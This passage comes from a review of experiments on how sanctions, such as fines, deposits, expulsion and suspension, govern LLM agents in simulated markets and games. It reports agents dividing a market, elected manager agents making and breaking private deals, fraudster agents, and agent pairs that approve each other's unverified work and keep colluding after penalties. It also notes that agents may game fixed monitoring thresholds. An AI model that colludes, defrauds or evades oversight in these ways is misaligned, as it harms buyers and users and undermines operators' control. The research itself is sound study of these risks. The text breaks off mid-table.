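The removals were not aimed at misconduct. Of 701 proposals to remove members, 689 selected agents by a rule in the code rather than by name. In the examples Rehm prints, the rule depends on an agent's place in a list, how long it has been a member, or whether it has too little food. One law removed any agent whose last catch and savings together came to less than the 7 fish it needed. This law could remove an agent that had fished with restraint and keep one that had overfished. Rehm does not count how often the removed agents had broken a rule, so we cannot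 tell whether misconduct raised an agent's risk of removal.

The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Deliberate removal does not count as starving, so a group that expelled four of its five members could still count as a success.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0% | 2.5% |

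Self-government seems to have helped when fish were abundant, but the evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. Removal can hardly explain the difference, since only three of the laws that passed in this fishery could remove anyone. Caps on catches were far more common and passed about a third of the time.

In the fatal fishery, the agents mostly rejected the removals that could have saved the group. Many proposals went further than necessary, and 91 of the 118 that named a victim would have removed at least two members. Agents voted for such a proposal 6 per cent of the time when it would have removed them, and only 18 per cent of the time when they would have stayed.

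Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate in the fatal fishery from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. Giving the group a shared store of 100 fish at the start instead raised the success rate by the same amount, but 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, so exclusion was largely unnecessary with enough reserves.

Removing an agent helped in this fishery because the remaining agents needed less food, and it would have helped just as much if the removed agent had behaved perfectly. Expulsion as a punishment works differently, by giving the other members a reason to cooperate. Rehm's results therefore cannot show whether the threat of expulsion deters overfishing.

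A separate test suggests that procedural rules make agents less likely to vote to remove a peer. Rehm gave models a fixed proposal to remove one agent and asked them to vote. With no added text, they approved the removal in 50 per cent of cases. Approval fell to 22.5 per cent when Rehm told them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposal had. Telling the models that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval less, to 39.6 per cent.

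The way a proposal was presented also affected how agents voted. In another test, Rehm reused a law from one of the games. When the preview showed who would be removed immediately, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the same law delayed the removal until the stock fell to a low level and named nobody, 54.7 per cent of votes were in favour. Most voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it. A platform that lets agents vote on expulsion could therefore get very different results depending on whether it asks them about a general rule or a particular member.

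### Refusing to cooperate with bad partners

Agents can also sanction a defector by no longer cooperating with it, which is milder than expelling it. Tewolde and colleagues tested this sanction in their four dilemmas. Under repetition, an agent keeps the same partner and can respond directly to what that partner did. Under reputation, it meets a random new partner each round and sees that partner's recent record. Agents cannot refuse a partner, so they can avoid being exploited only by defecting too.

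The researchers tested two versions of reputation. The simpler one shows what happened in a partner's last three rounds. The fuller one also shows the records of the agents the partner met, so an observer can tell whether the partner cheated an honest agent or retaliated against a defector.

They compared these with two arrangements that do not rely on retaliation. Under mediation, agents can let a neutral third party choose their actions according to a plan they know in advance. Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents propose and vote on the mediators and contracts.

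In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | Average score of the six models | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
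| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation was much less effective than repetition, although both could sustain full cooperation in theory. The fuller record did not help and may have made things worse, but the difference between the two versions is within the margins of error (0.138 and 0.097).

The prisoner's dilemma shows what reputation would have to achieve. In this study's version, an agent gains 1 unit by defecting, and a cooperative partner is worth 2 units more to it than a defecting one. The game continues with probability 0.8 after each round. Let *a* be the chance that the next partner cooperates with an agent that has just cooperated, and *b* the chance that it cooperates with one that has just defected. If partners look only at the latest round, defecting once does not pay when

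1 ≤ 0.8 × 2 × (*a* − *b*)

The difference between *a* and *b* must therefore be at least 0.625. The agents defected against recent defectors 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but they did not reliably reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record. Punishing defectors is a weak incentive to cooperate if cooperators are treated badly too, as happens when an operator also bans honest agents.

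The models' explanations suggest why this happened. In the reputation condition, 58 per cent of them mentioned uncertainty about what the other agent would do, and none cited reciprocity. Longer records also seemed to reduce cooperation. More surprisingly, so did a higher chance of future rounds, which should have made a good reputation more valuable.

The selection result is more encouraging for the other arrangements. To imitate deployers switching to more successful models, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models that earned more took a larger share. The models did not learn during the run. Without any arrangement, selection removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with each other. The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation, the arrangement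 most like a marketplace with ratings, because their method requires fixed match-ups between models. Whether selection would improve that arrangement is therefore unknown. The tests also assume accurate records, which agents on a real platform may try to manipulate.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that affect cooperation, apart from the sanctions themselves.

| Study | Goal or pressure | Rounds | Cost to the agent that sanctions | Models |
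|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No goal stated | 15 | 1 token for each punishment | Models from 2024 and early 2025 |
| Teo | No goal stated in the neutral version | 10 | 1 token for each point | Qwen 2.5, from 2024 |
| Rehm | Each agent needs 7 fish a round | Up to 12 | None for voting | Smaller and mid-sized models from 2025 and 2026 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own points | 80% chance of another round | None; defecting pays more in that round | GPT-4o from 2024, others from 2025 |

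Instructions and the number of rounds appear to strongly affect whether a model cooperates. GPT-4o never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' 15-round game, where it was given no goal. It free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game without any added arrangement, where it played once and was told to maximise its own points. The payoffs also differed, and the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Even so, an operator should not assume that a model that cooperates in one setting will still cooperate when a deployer tells it to maximise profit.

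More reasoning does not consistently help or harm cooperation. The o1 models free-rode heavily, but the non-reasoning models in Tewolde and colleagues' study also defected when nothing discouraged it. In Rehm's fatal fishery, reasoning helped groups survive. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes an agent better at finding the choice that benefits it, whether that is free-riding or cooperating.

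The length of the game had less consistent effects. The largest instruction-tuned model in Teo's study contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. The smaller ones did not respond to this difference, and none of the models reliably defected in the last round. If an agent responds to the general description of a game but not to which round it is in, a threat of future punishment may have little influence on its choices.

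None of these studies tested the most capable models available in the autumn of 2026, which limits all the comparisons. The two studies that let agents pay to punish each other used the oldest models, so they provide the least evidence about how current agents would use that power.

The cost of punishment makes it hard for peers to enforce rules even if they punish the right agents. In both public goods games, a punishment destroys 4 tokens, while each extra token contributed adds 0.6, so one punishment must raise later contributions by at least 6.7 tokens before the group benefits. A free-rider that starts contributing everything makes up for one punishment within one round. But if the target does not change its behaviour, as Teo's agents seem not to have done, every punishment makes the group poorer. Punishment had the same price in Ng and Shen's barter market, where peer punishment also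 did badly.

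## Does enforcement by the operator work?

An operator can sanction agents without relying on other agents to pay for it. In experiments, such sanctions have reduced collusion and fraud, mainly through fines, forfeited deposits and the removal of agents that researchers had instructed to cheat. It is much less clear whether suspending offenders makes the remaining agents behave better.

### A market that two firms can divide

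The most detailed experiment is in *Institutional AI*, from January 2026. Two language-model agents each run a firm, and both firms can make products A and B. Each round, a firm decides how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total. Economists call this Cournot competition: firms choose quantities, and the total quantity determines the price. Here the formula for each product is

price = 100 − (units made by both firms) / 2

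Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and Firm 2's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.30, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. Neither can earn more by changing only its own quantities.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its rival, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Buyers get 60 units of each product instead of 73.

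The agents cannot message each other, but they see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and they keep notes. They are told to maximise long-run profit. The researchers took this market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which Lin, Ojha and colleagues found that such agents divided the products between themselves without being told to.

### How the study measures collusion

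The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. They measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation of a firm's output across its products. With two products, this equals the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum, so it is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one.

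Some specialisation is normal because each firm has a cheaper product. The researchers therefore calculated how far each measure exceeds its competitive level:

excess = (observed value − competitive value) / competitive value

They then sorted the runs into five tiers. The table's last column shows the specialisation thresholds as the share of output a firm devotes to its main product, which is 64 per cent under competition.

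| Tier | Specialisation excess | Concentration excess | Share of output in main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | 0 or less | and 0 or less | Up to 64% |
| 1, mild | Any positive excess below tier 2 | or any positive excess below tier 2 | Above 64% |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | or above 0.15 | Above 67% |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | or above 0.50 | Above 74% |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | or above 0.80 | Above 84% |

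A run also reaches tier 3 if specialisation exceeds 0.50 and concentration exceeds 0.30, and tier 4 if they exceed 1.00 and 0.50.

The tiers describe who makes what, which can be a poor guide to what buyers pay. In Lin, Ojha and colleagues' study, firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms do this with opposite products, each product sells for $57.50, which is less than under competition, but the run would still count as severe collusion.

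### Signals, fines and credits

In the enforcement condition, a monitoring program checks the market each round for four signals:

1. The firms change their quantities in the same direction at the same time, by at least a set percentage.
2. The firms' quantities of a product stay very similar for several rounds.
3. One firm dominates a product (high concentration).
4. A firm makes mostly one product (high specialisation).

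These are fixed calculations that don't use a language model. A second program then applies the penalties that a published rule file allows and logs each one.

A firm first gets a warning, which costs nothing. If the signals persist, the program fines it 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent, then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. The last step is suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which the firm produces nothing. The rules allow suspension only after sustained coordination.

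Firms can also earn a credit by improving for two consecutive rounds, and each credit they use lowers their fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits, which expire over time. It gets no reduction while concentration is above 0.65. That threshold is lenient, because a concentration of 0.65 is 21 per cent above the competitive level and still counts as moderate collusion.

In every round, each firm sees a notice that lists the monitored behaviour, its own status and fines, and the other firm's status. The notice also includes advice on how to recover, for example by diversifying across products.

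Even the smallest fine, $630 (35 per cent of $1,800), exceeds the gain of about $356 per round that a firm makes by dividing the market. A fine deters collusion if the expected fine at least equals the gain, so this one deters a firm that expects to pay it in 56 per cent of the rounds in which it colludes.

### Collusion with and without enforcement

The researchers compared enforcement with two other conditions. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the other, their instructions included a written prohibition on coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output. These instructions also included a warning that someone might monitor the firms, but no penalties.

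Each condition had 90 runs. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against each other, which makes six combinations with 15 runs each.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 1, mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2, moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3, strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
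| Tier 4, severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean specialisation excess (more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six combinations. Runs with the same models are not fully independent, so the researchers also ran a stricter test that treats each combination as a single observation. It gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six combinations. The written prohibition had no consistent effect, and for two copies of GPT-5 Mini the mean tier was higher with it (3.60) than without (2.93).

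The market's behaviour clearly changed, but which part of the enforcement changed it is less clear. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not coordinated for long enough. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of fines. The threat of suspension may have influenced firms that were never suspended, but no condition had the same fines without that threat.

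The main comparison also combines notices, fines and credits, though the researchers varied some of these parts in a small preliminary test. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the firms were simply following the advice to diversify. The researchers chose the fines and credits through pilot runs that dropped weaker settings, which gives enforcement an advantage unless they also tuned the wording of the prohibition.

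Another problem with the result is that the tiers are calculated from concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities for which the program penalised firms. A firm that diversified just enough to avoid fines would improve its tier whether or not buyers benefited. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell from $79,829 without governance to $66,815 with enforcement, but fines contributed to that drop, so it does not show that prices also fell.

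Suspending a firm could hardly have helped buyers in this market. With one firm gone, the other has a monopoly on both products. It earns the most by making 55 units of its cheaper product and 45 of the other, which sell for $72.50 and $77.50. Its profit is then $3,025 a round, more than twice what it earns under competition. Suspending one colluder therefore rewards the other, and buyers pay more than they did when the firms divided the market.

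This effect is small when there are more sellers. If five identical firms with costs of $45 compete, the price is $54.20, and suspending one raises it only to $56. However, Lee and colleagues note that research on collusion among language-model agents often uses markets with only two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

### A manager inside the group

An operator could also appoint an agent as enforcer, or let the agents elect one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a public goods game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to each member of the group.

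One of the five is the manager, who sees what each member contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens from its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 from a member or gives 3 to one.

The table shows how often agents cooperated in groups built on a single model, with the average contribution in brackets. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group can reach 100 per cent cooperation while keeping half of its tokens.

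| Model | No messages, no manager | Same conditions, second test | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) | 96–100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) | 96–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) | 96–100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) | 96–100% |
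| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 62% (5.7) | 56–76% |

The ranges for the first four models come from a test that used elected managers and varied what agents believed about the other players. Qwen's range covers permanent, elected and rotating managers.

Seyedin and colleagues found that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 95 per cent when agents could exchange messages, and to 100 per cent when the group also had a manager that could punish them. The manager can therefore account for only about 5 points of the full increase, which the paper emphasises. Qwen reached 62 per cent with messages alone, which is within its range with a manager.

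The results also vary a lot between tests. The results for DeepSeek and Gemini each differ by more than 30 points between the first two columns, although the conditions were the same. Each figure comes from at most five runs, and Seyedin and colleagues give no measure of variation.

Mixed groups are a fairer comparison because agents could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. Each group had five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5 per cent, while the other five fell by 9 to 19.5 points. This suggests that enforcement matters most when a group contains habitual free-riders, although each mix had only two runs without a manager.

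It is unclear whether the sanctions made the difference. In another test, a permanent manager from one model supervised four workers from another. The results list no punishments or rewards for any of the six pairings, yet Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time. If this is correct, the possibility of a sanction may have been enough, or the manager's messages and own contributions may have encouraged the workers. Unused sanctions cannot explain why Claude workers contributed 10.0 tokens on average under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager.

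#### When others cannot see the punishment

Seyedin and colleagues also reduced oversight of the manager. Normally everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In a hidden version, only the target knew. In an anonymous version, the target lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why.

The researchers then measured how often agents broke their promises about contributions, counting a gap of more than 5 tokens or 25 per cent of the promised amount. When punishment was anonymous rather than open, the rate rose from 0 to 2.0 per cent for Claude, from 0 to 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from 0 to 4.3 per cent for Grok. Qwen stayed at about 21 per cent and DeepSeek at zero. Gemini rose from 4.2 to 7.3 per cent, and reached 11.3 per cent when punishment was hidden.

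Most of these increases are small enough to be due to chance. An increase is still plausible, because an agent that does not know why it lost tokens cannot tell what to change.

#### What elected managers did with the job

Agents voted for a manager every five rounds and could send private messages to voters beforehand. When the job had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals. When it paid 5 tokens per round, three more models also offered them.

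| Model | Deal offers without salary, per 100 agent-rounds | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Not all of these offers were corrupt. One typical message from Claude asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperated, which is what a good manager should do. Of the deals the researchers could trace to the end, the parties kept only 18 per cent, while voters broke 39 per cent and managers broke 33 per cent.

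Elections rarely removed the manager. Groups built on one model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposing vote, so the manager could win without a majority. An operator that delegates enforcement to an elected agent would therefore need its own power to dismiss that agent, because it can't rely on the next election to correct a bad choice.

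### Taking deposits from dishonest sellers

A forfeited deposit is a more selective penalty than the fines in the two-firm market because it depends on what one seller did in one sale. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a shop in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 for passing off a low-quality item as high quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying.

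In one version, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach an $8 deposit to a high-quality listing. A buyer who challenged a false description paid $1 and received the deposit. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of false listings, a seller's average profit from deception is 6 − 8*p* dollars. Honest selling is at least as profitable once *p* reaches 25 per cent.

With deposits, the average number of counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. The counterfeit share of sales fell from about 13 to 3 per cent. Sellers also earned more. These averages come from only five runs, and results varied widely between them.

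The benefit of deposits depended on the sellers' circumstances. In another set of runs, sellers exchanged messages that put them under financial pressure. When the messages described a price war, deposits made little difference: there were 8.0 counterfeit sales per run, compared with 9.8 for ratings alone. Lei and colleagues suggest that thinner margins reduce the advantage of honest selling. An operator might therefore have to monitor prices and adjust deposits as they change.

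### Removing agents that always cheat

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested removing agents from a simulated social network of 100 ordinary agents and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters had instructions to persuade as many others as possible to transfer money, and they could coordinate in private.

A separate language model read each agent's public posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and removed agents above a threshold. It caught 74.5 per cent of the fraudsters built on DeepSeek-V3 and removed no ordinary agents.

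| Fraudsters' model | Ordinary agents defrauded, no removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% | 2% |

The improvement from removal is larger than the variation between comparable runs without intervention, in which DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters deceived between 11 and 18 per cent of the ordinary agents. Warning labels worked less well, reducing the share deceived from 15 to 10 per cent. When all ordinary agents had instructions to warn each other about fraud, the share fell to 2 per cent without any bans.

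Zero false positives is encouraging, but it does not guarantee a zero rate on a real platform. A monitor that wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest agents has about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none out of 100. If only 2 per cent of a platform's agents were fraudsters, most of that monitor's bans would be wrong.

Ren and colleagues' experiment shows that removing fraudsters protects their victims. Because the fraudsters had a fixed goal, the experiment cannot show that a ban persuades agents to stop cheating.

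Ng and Shen's barter market has a similar limitation, because the cheats they added were scripts that always defected. In the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived, honest agents earned 318 units both with and without the automatic regulator. The regulator helped them only as the cheats became numerous. In the last 50 rounds, when cheats made up 47 per cent of the traders, honest agents earned 319 units with the regulator and 283 without it.

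This pattern fits the idea that the regulator mainly kept cheats out of the market, since it brought no visible benefit when all the traders could choose how to behave. Suspension and fines were again combined, and each version was run once. In another version, where traders could cut their links to bad partners and request new ones, honest agents earned 336 units in the last 50 rounds. The operator's power to suspend therefore offered no clear advantage over letting traders choose whom to deal with.

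### The missing test of selective exclusion

No published experiment appears to compare suspending only the agents that defect with both restricting every agent and restricting none, although existing experiments each include part of this comparison. Idowu and colleagues list temporary removal as a sanction, but only as a proposal adapted from human institutions.

| Study | Main sanction | Could the offenders choose to stop? | Compared with blanket restriction? |
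|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Fines | Yes | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Lost tokens | Yes | No |
| Lei and colleagues | Forfeited deposits | Yes | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Removal | No, they had instructions to defraud | No |
| Ng and Shen | Fines, then suspension | The ordinary traders could, the scripted cheats could not | No |

A direct test would need a market with enough sellers that suspending one does not create a monopoly. Twenty agents would be enough, each told to maximise earnings and none told to cheat. The operator would use only suspension, not fines or credits, and the researchers would run the market in five versions.

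| Version | Whom the operator suspends | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nobody | Shows how often agents defect anyway |
| Announced selective | Agents caught defecting, under a rule that everyone knows | Combines removal and deterrence |
| Unannounced selective | The same, but the others learn neither the rule nor the reason for an absence | Shows the effect of removal without a known threat |
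| Random | As many agents as in the announced version, chosen by lot | Shows what happens when suspension does not depend on conduct |
| Blanket | Everyone, for the same total time | Shows whether targeting matters |

To make the blanket version comparable to selective suspension, the researchers would match the amount of trading lost under each. If selective suspensions total 40 agent-rounds in a typical run, the blanket version should close the whole market for two rounds.

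The best measure of deterrence is the behaviour of agents that the operator never suspends. If they defect less when they know the rule, the threat has worked. If the two selective versions produce the same result and both do better than no restriction, the benefit comes from removing offenders. The researchers should also measure what buyers receive, using something other than the signals that trigger suspension. Otherwise the result could have the same weakness as the collusion tiers.

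In a simulation, the researchers know what each agent did, so they can set how often the operator makes mistakes. They could test perfect detection first, then a detection rate of 50 per cent with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. That would show whether selective suspension still works better than a blanket restriction when the operator sometimes suspends the wrong agent.

A test of enforcement should continue after suspended agents leave, because the remaining offenders can influence newcomers. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to break the rules by approving each other's work, because approval earned a reward. When a new agent replaced one member of the pair and the reward continued, pairs built on GPT-6-Luna returned to mutual approval within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs. When new agents replaced both members, this happened in 2 of 15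 runs. An operator that suspends only one member of a colluding group may therefore see the collusion resume.

One run per version would not be enough. Agents in the same market affect each other, so each run counts as a single observation however many agents it contains. Suppose suspension reduces defection from 30 to 20 per cent and the results of individual runs have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 36 runs of each version, or 180 in total. *Institutional AI* used 270 runs, so an experiment of this size is feasible, although 20 agents per market would make each run more expensive.

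## How does the design of a sanction change what agents do next?

A sanction can change what an agent does next in three ways. The agent can read a notice of the penalty and adapt, its deployer can repair or reconfigure it, or the platform can block it from acting. Only blocking works without a response from the agent or its deployer.

### Deterrence and containment

A sanction can work by deterrence, which changes what an agent chooses to do, or by containment, which limits what it can do. Many agents keep no memory from one task to the next, so an earlier sanction may not deter them.

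Suppose an agent without memory cheats in 30 per cent of its trades, and the operator fines it for one of them. If nothing in the agent's next input mentions the fine, the chance that it cheats in its next trade is still 30 per cent, even if the operator doubles the fine. However, a rate limit that cuts the agent from 100 trades an hour to 10 reduces its cheating from about 30 times an hour to about 3.

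Such an agent can still respond to a threat in its current instructions. An operator could therefore add the rules and the agent's sanction record to every session, so that the agent doesn't need to remember them. This helps only if the agent acts on the information, which it may not do. Teo's agents, for example, kept contributing about as much as before when others punished them, and TomWikiAssist responded to its block by publishing complaints.

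The deployer can also respond on the agent's behalf. *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes much of what agents do on Moltbook to configuration files that humans write, although some files leave the agent more freedom than others. A deployer who receives a warning can edit the file, which changes the agent's behavior without the agent learning of the penalty. How often deployers do this is unknown. The field evidence on how agents respond to feedback concerns rewards rather than penalties. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes.

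### Graduated sanctions for agents without memory

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a full set of sanctions for a shared knowledge base in which agents submit entries, review them and vote on them. The sanctions start mild and become stricter, an idea taken from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water, and identified graduated sanctions as one of the principles behind lasting cooperation. A villager remembers a first warning and has to live with the neighbours afterwards, but Johnson points out that an agent may remember nothing and that losing an identity has few social consequences for it, so the platform must also enforce each sanction technically.

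The sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, loss of privileges and finally bans. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count more than poor content. The platform publishes its rules and each agent's sanction status in a form that software can query, and holds agents and deployers responsible for checking them. For the more severe sanctions, it also notifies the deployer, who can pause the agent, fix it and resume running it.

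The platform quarantines malfunctioning agents instead of applying the ordinary sanctions. It treats random errors, such as duplicate submissions or erratic votes, as signs of a malfunction, and a systematic bias related to the quality of the entries as a sign of manipulation. Quarantine reduces an agent's voting weight and moves its contributions to a low-priority queue, but does not count towards a ban. If the agent still malfunctions when the quarantine's time limit expires, it faces the ordinary sanctions.

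The time limit on quarantine matters because a manipulative agent could add random errors to look broken. A deployer can also start a quarantine by reporting a fault, and could use this as an excuse after an offence. The limit restricts how long either trick can work, but not how often a deployer can repeat it.

Johnson tested parts of the proposal in a simulation with 100 scripted agents, including honest, lazy, malicious and broken ones. He ran each of two scenarios 30 times, with 500 rounds per run. No agent collected enough violations to trigger a sanction, so switching sanctions off changed nothing. Either the voting system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or the thresholds were too lenient.

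The protocol improved the knowledge base. In the milder scenario, 82.6 per cent of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1 per cent under a simple majority vote. But this improvement came from hiding votes until the end and giving more weight to agents with better records. Johnson also reports that 3.3 to 6.8 per cent of honest and broken agents received serious sanctions, which contradicts the finding that no sanction occurred. These error rates are therefore unusable, and the sanctions remain untested.

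### Penalties and replacement in a colluding pair

*Sticky Collusion* (October 2026) measures what agents do after a penalty. Cahyono gave two agents separate pieces of code to check for bugs. Each agent then had to accept or reject the other's work, and a rule allowed it to accept only after reading the complete log of that work. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent could send only two messages of 200 characters, so rejecting was the only way to follow the rule.

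The scoring gave agents an incentive to break the rule. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work was correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work was correct. Most work was sound, so accepting it usually earned points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted each other's work.

Once a pair of agents had colluded twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed copies of it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

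| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

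Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion, but the collusion continued without it.

Both penalty conditions deducted the same number of points, but in one of them an audit message also told the agent that its violation was accepting without receiving the complete log. Collusion fell in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories with this message, but fell inconsistently without it. Operators should therefore explain penalties, although the message had much less effect on the other two models.

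The results are weaker evidence that agents ignore penalties, because a pair can still gain from colluding after the penalty. If both agents have done their work correctly and both accept, each earns 20 points and loses 10 to the penalty. If both reject, each earns nothing. A penalty of 20 points would remove the gain from colluding, but Cahyono did not test a penalty larger than 10.

After the reward had stopped, replacing one colluder with a new agent that had no memory ended mutual acceptance in every run, because the new agent always rejected. But the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. An operator that checked only for mutual acceptance would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

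Newcomers also learned to collude while the reward continued. With Gemini, collusion returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs when one colluder stayed, but in only 4 of 15 when new agents replaced both. DeepSeek pairs returned to collusion in every run either way. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was built on a different model. Removing one offender is therefore not enough if its partner and the incentive remain.

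Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion once the reward had stopped. Deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts left it in place in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. A marketplace operator can rarely wipe an agent's memory, because the memory belongs to the deployer's system. The operator could require a full reset before letting an agent return, but would have trouble verifying it.

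Cahyono also removed the cause by letting agents send complete logs. Former colluders then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. This shows that they used the logs once they had them. Obeying was now easy, so the result does not show that they had become more willing to obey an inconvenient rule.

The impossible rule makes this collusion unusual, so agents in a profitable cartel may behave differently. In a small additional test, GPT-6-Luna agents kept accepting without the logs but never lied to an auditor about it, even though telling the truth took 10 points from their partner. The results also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, the audit message reduced collusion to 1 of 20 rounds, although this test used only five histories.

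### Fines as prices

A penalty can also increase misconduct. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres began fining them for it. Parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra care instead of a sign that lateness was wrong.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models for the same effect. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and was told to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the agent knew about enforcement. In the small-fine version, an audit was "unlikely" and the fine was $2,400.

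The strict wording required certified suppliers, while the neutral wording only mentioned that a regulation existed. The table shows the share of compliant purchases for the five models that the small fine affected strongly under the neutral wording.

| Model | Strict, no fine mentioned | Strict, small fine | Neutral, no fine mentioned | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
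| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
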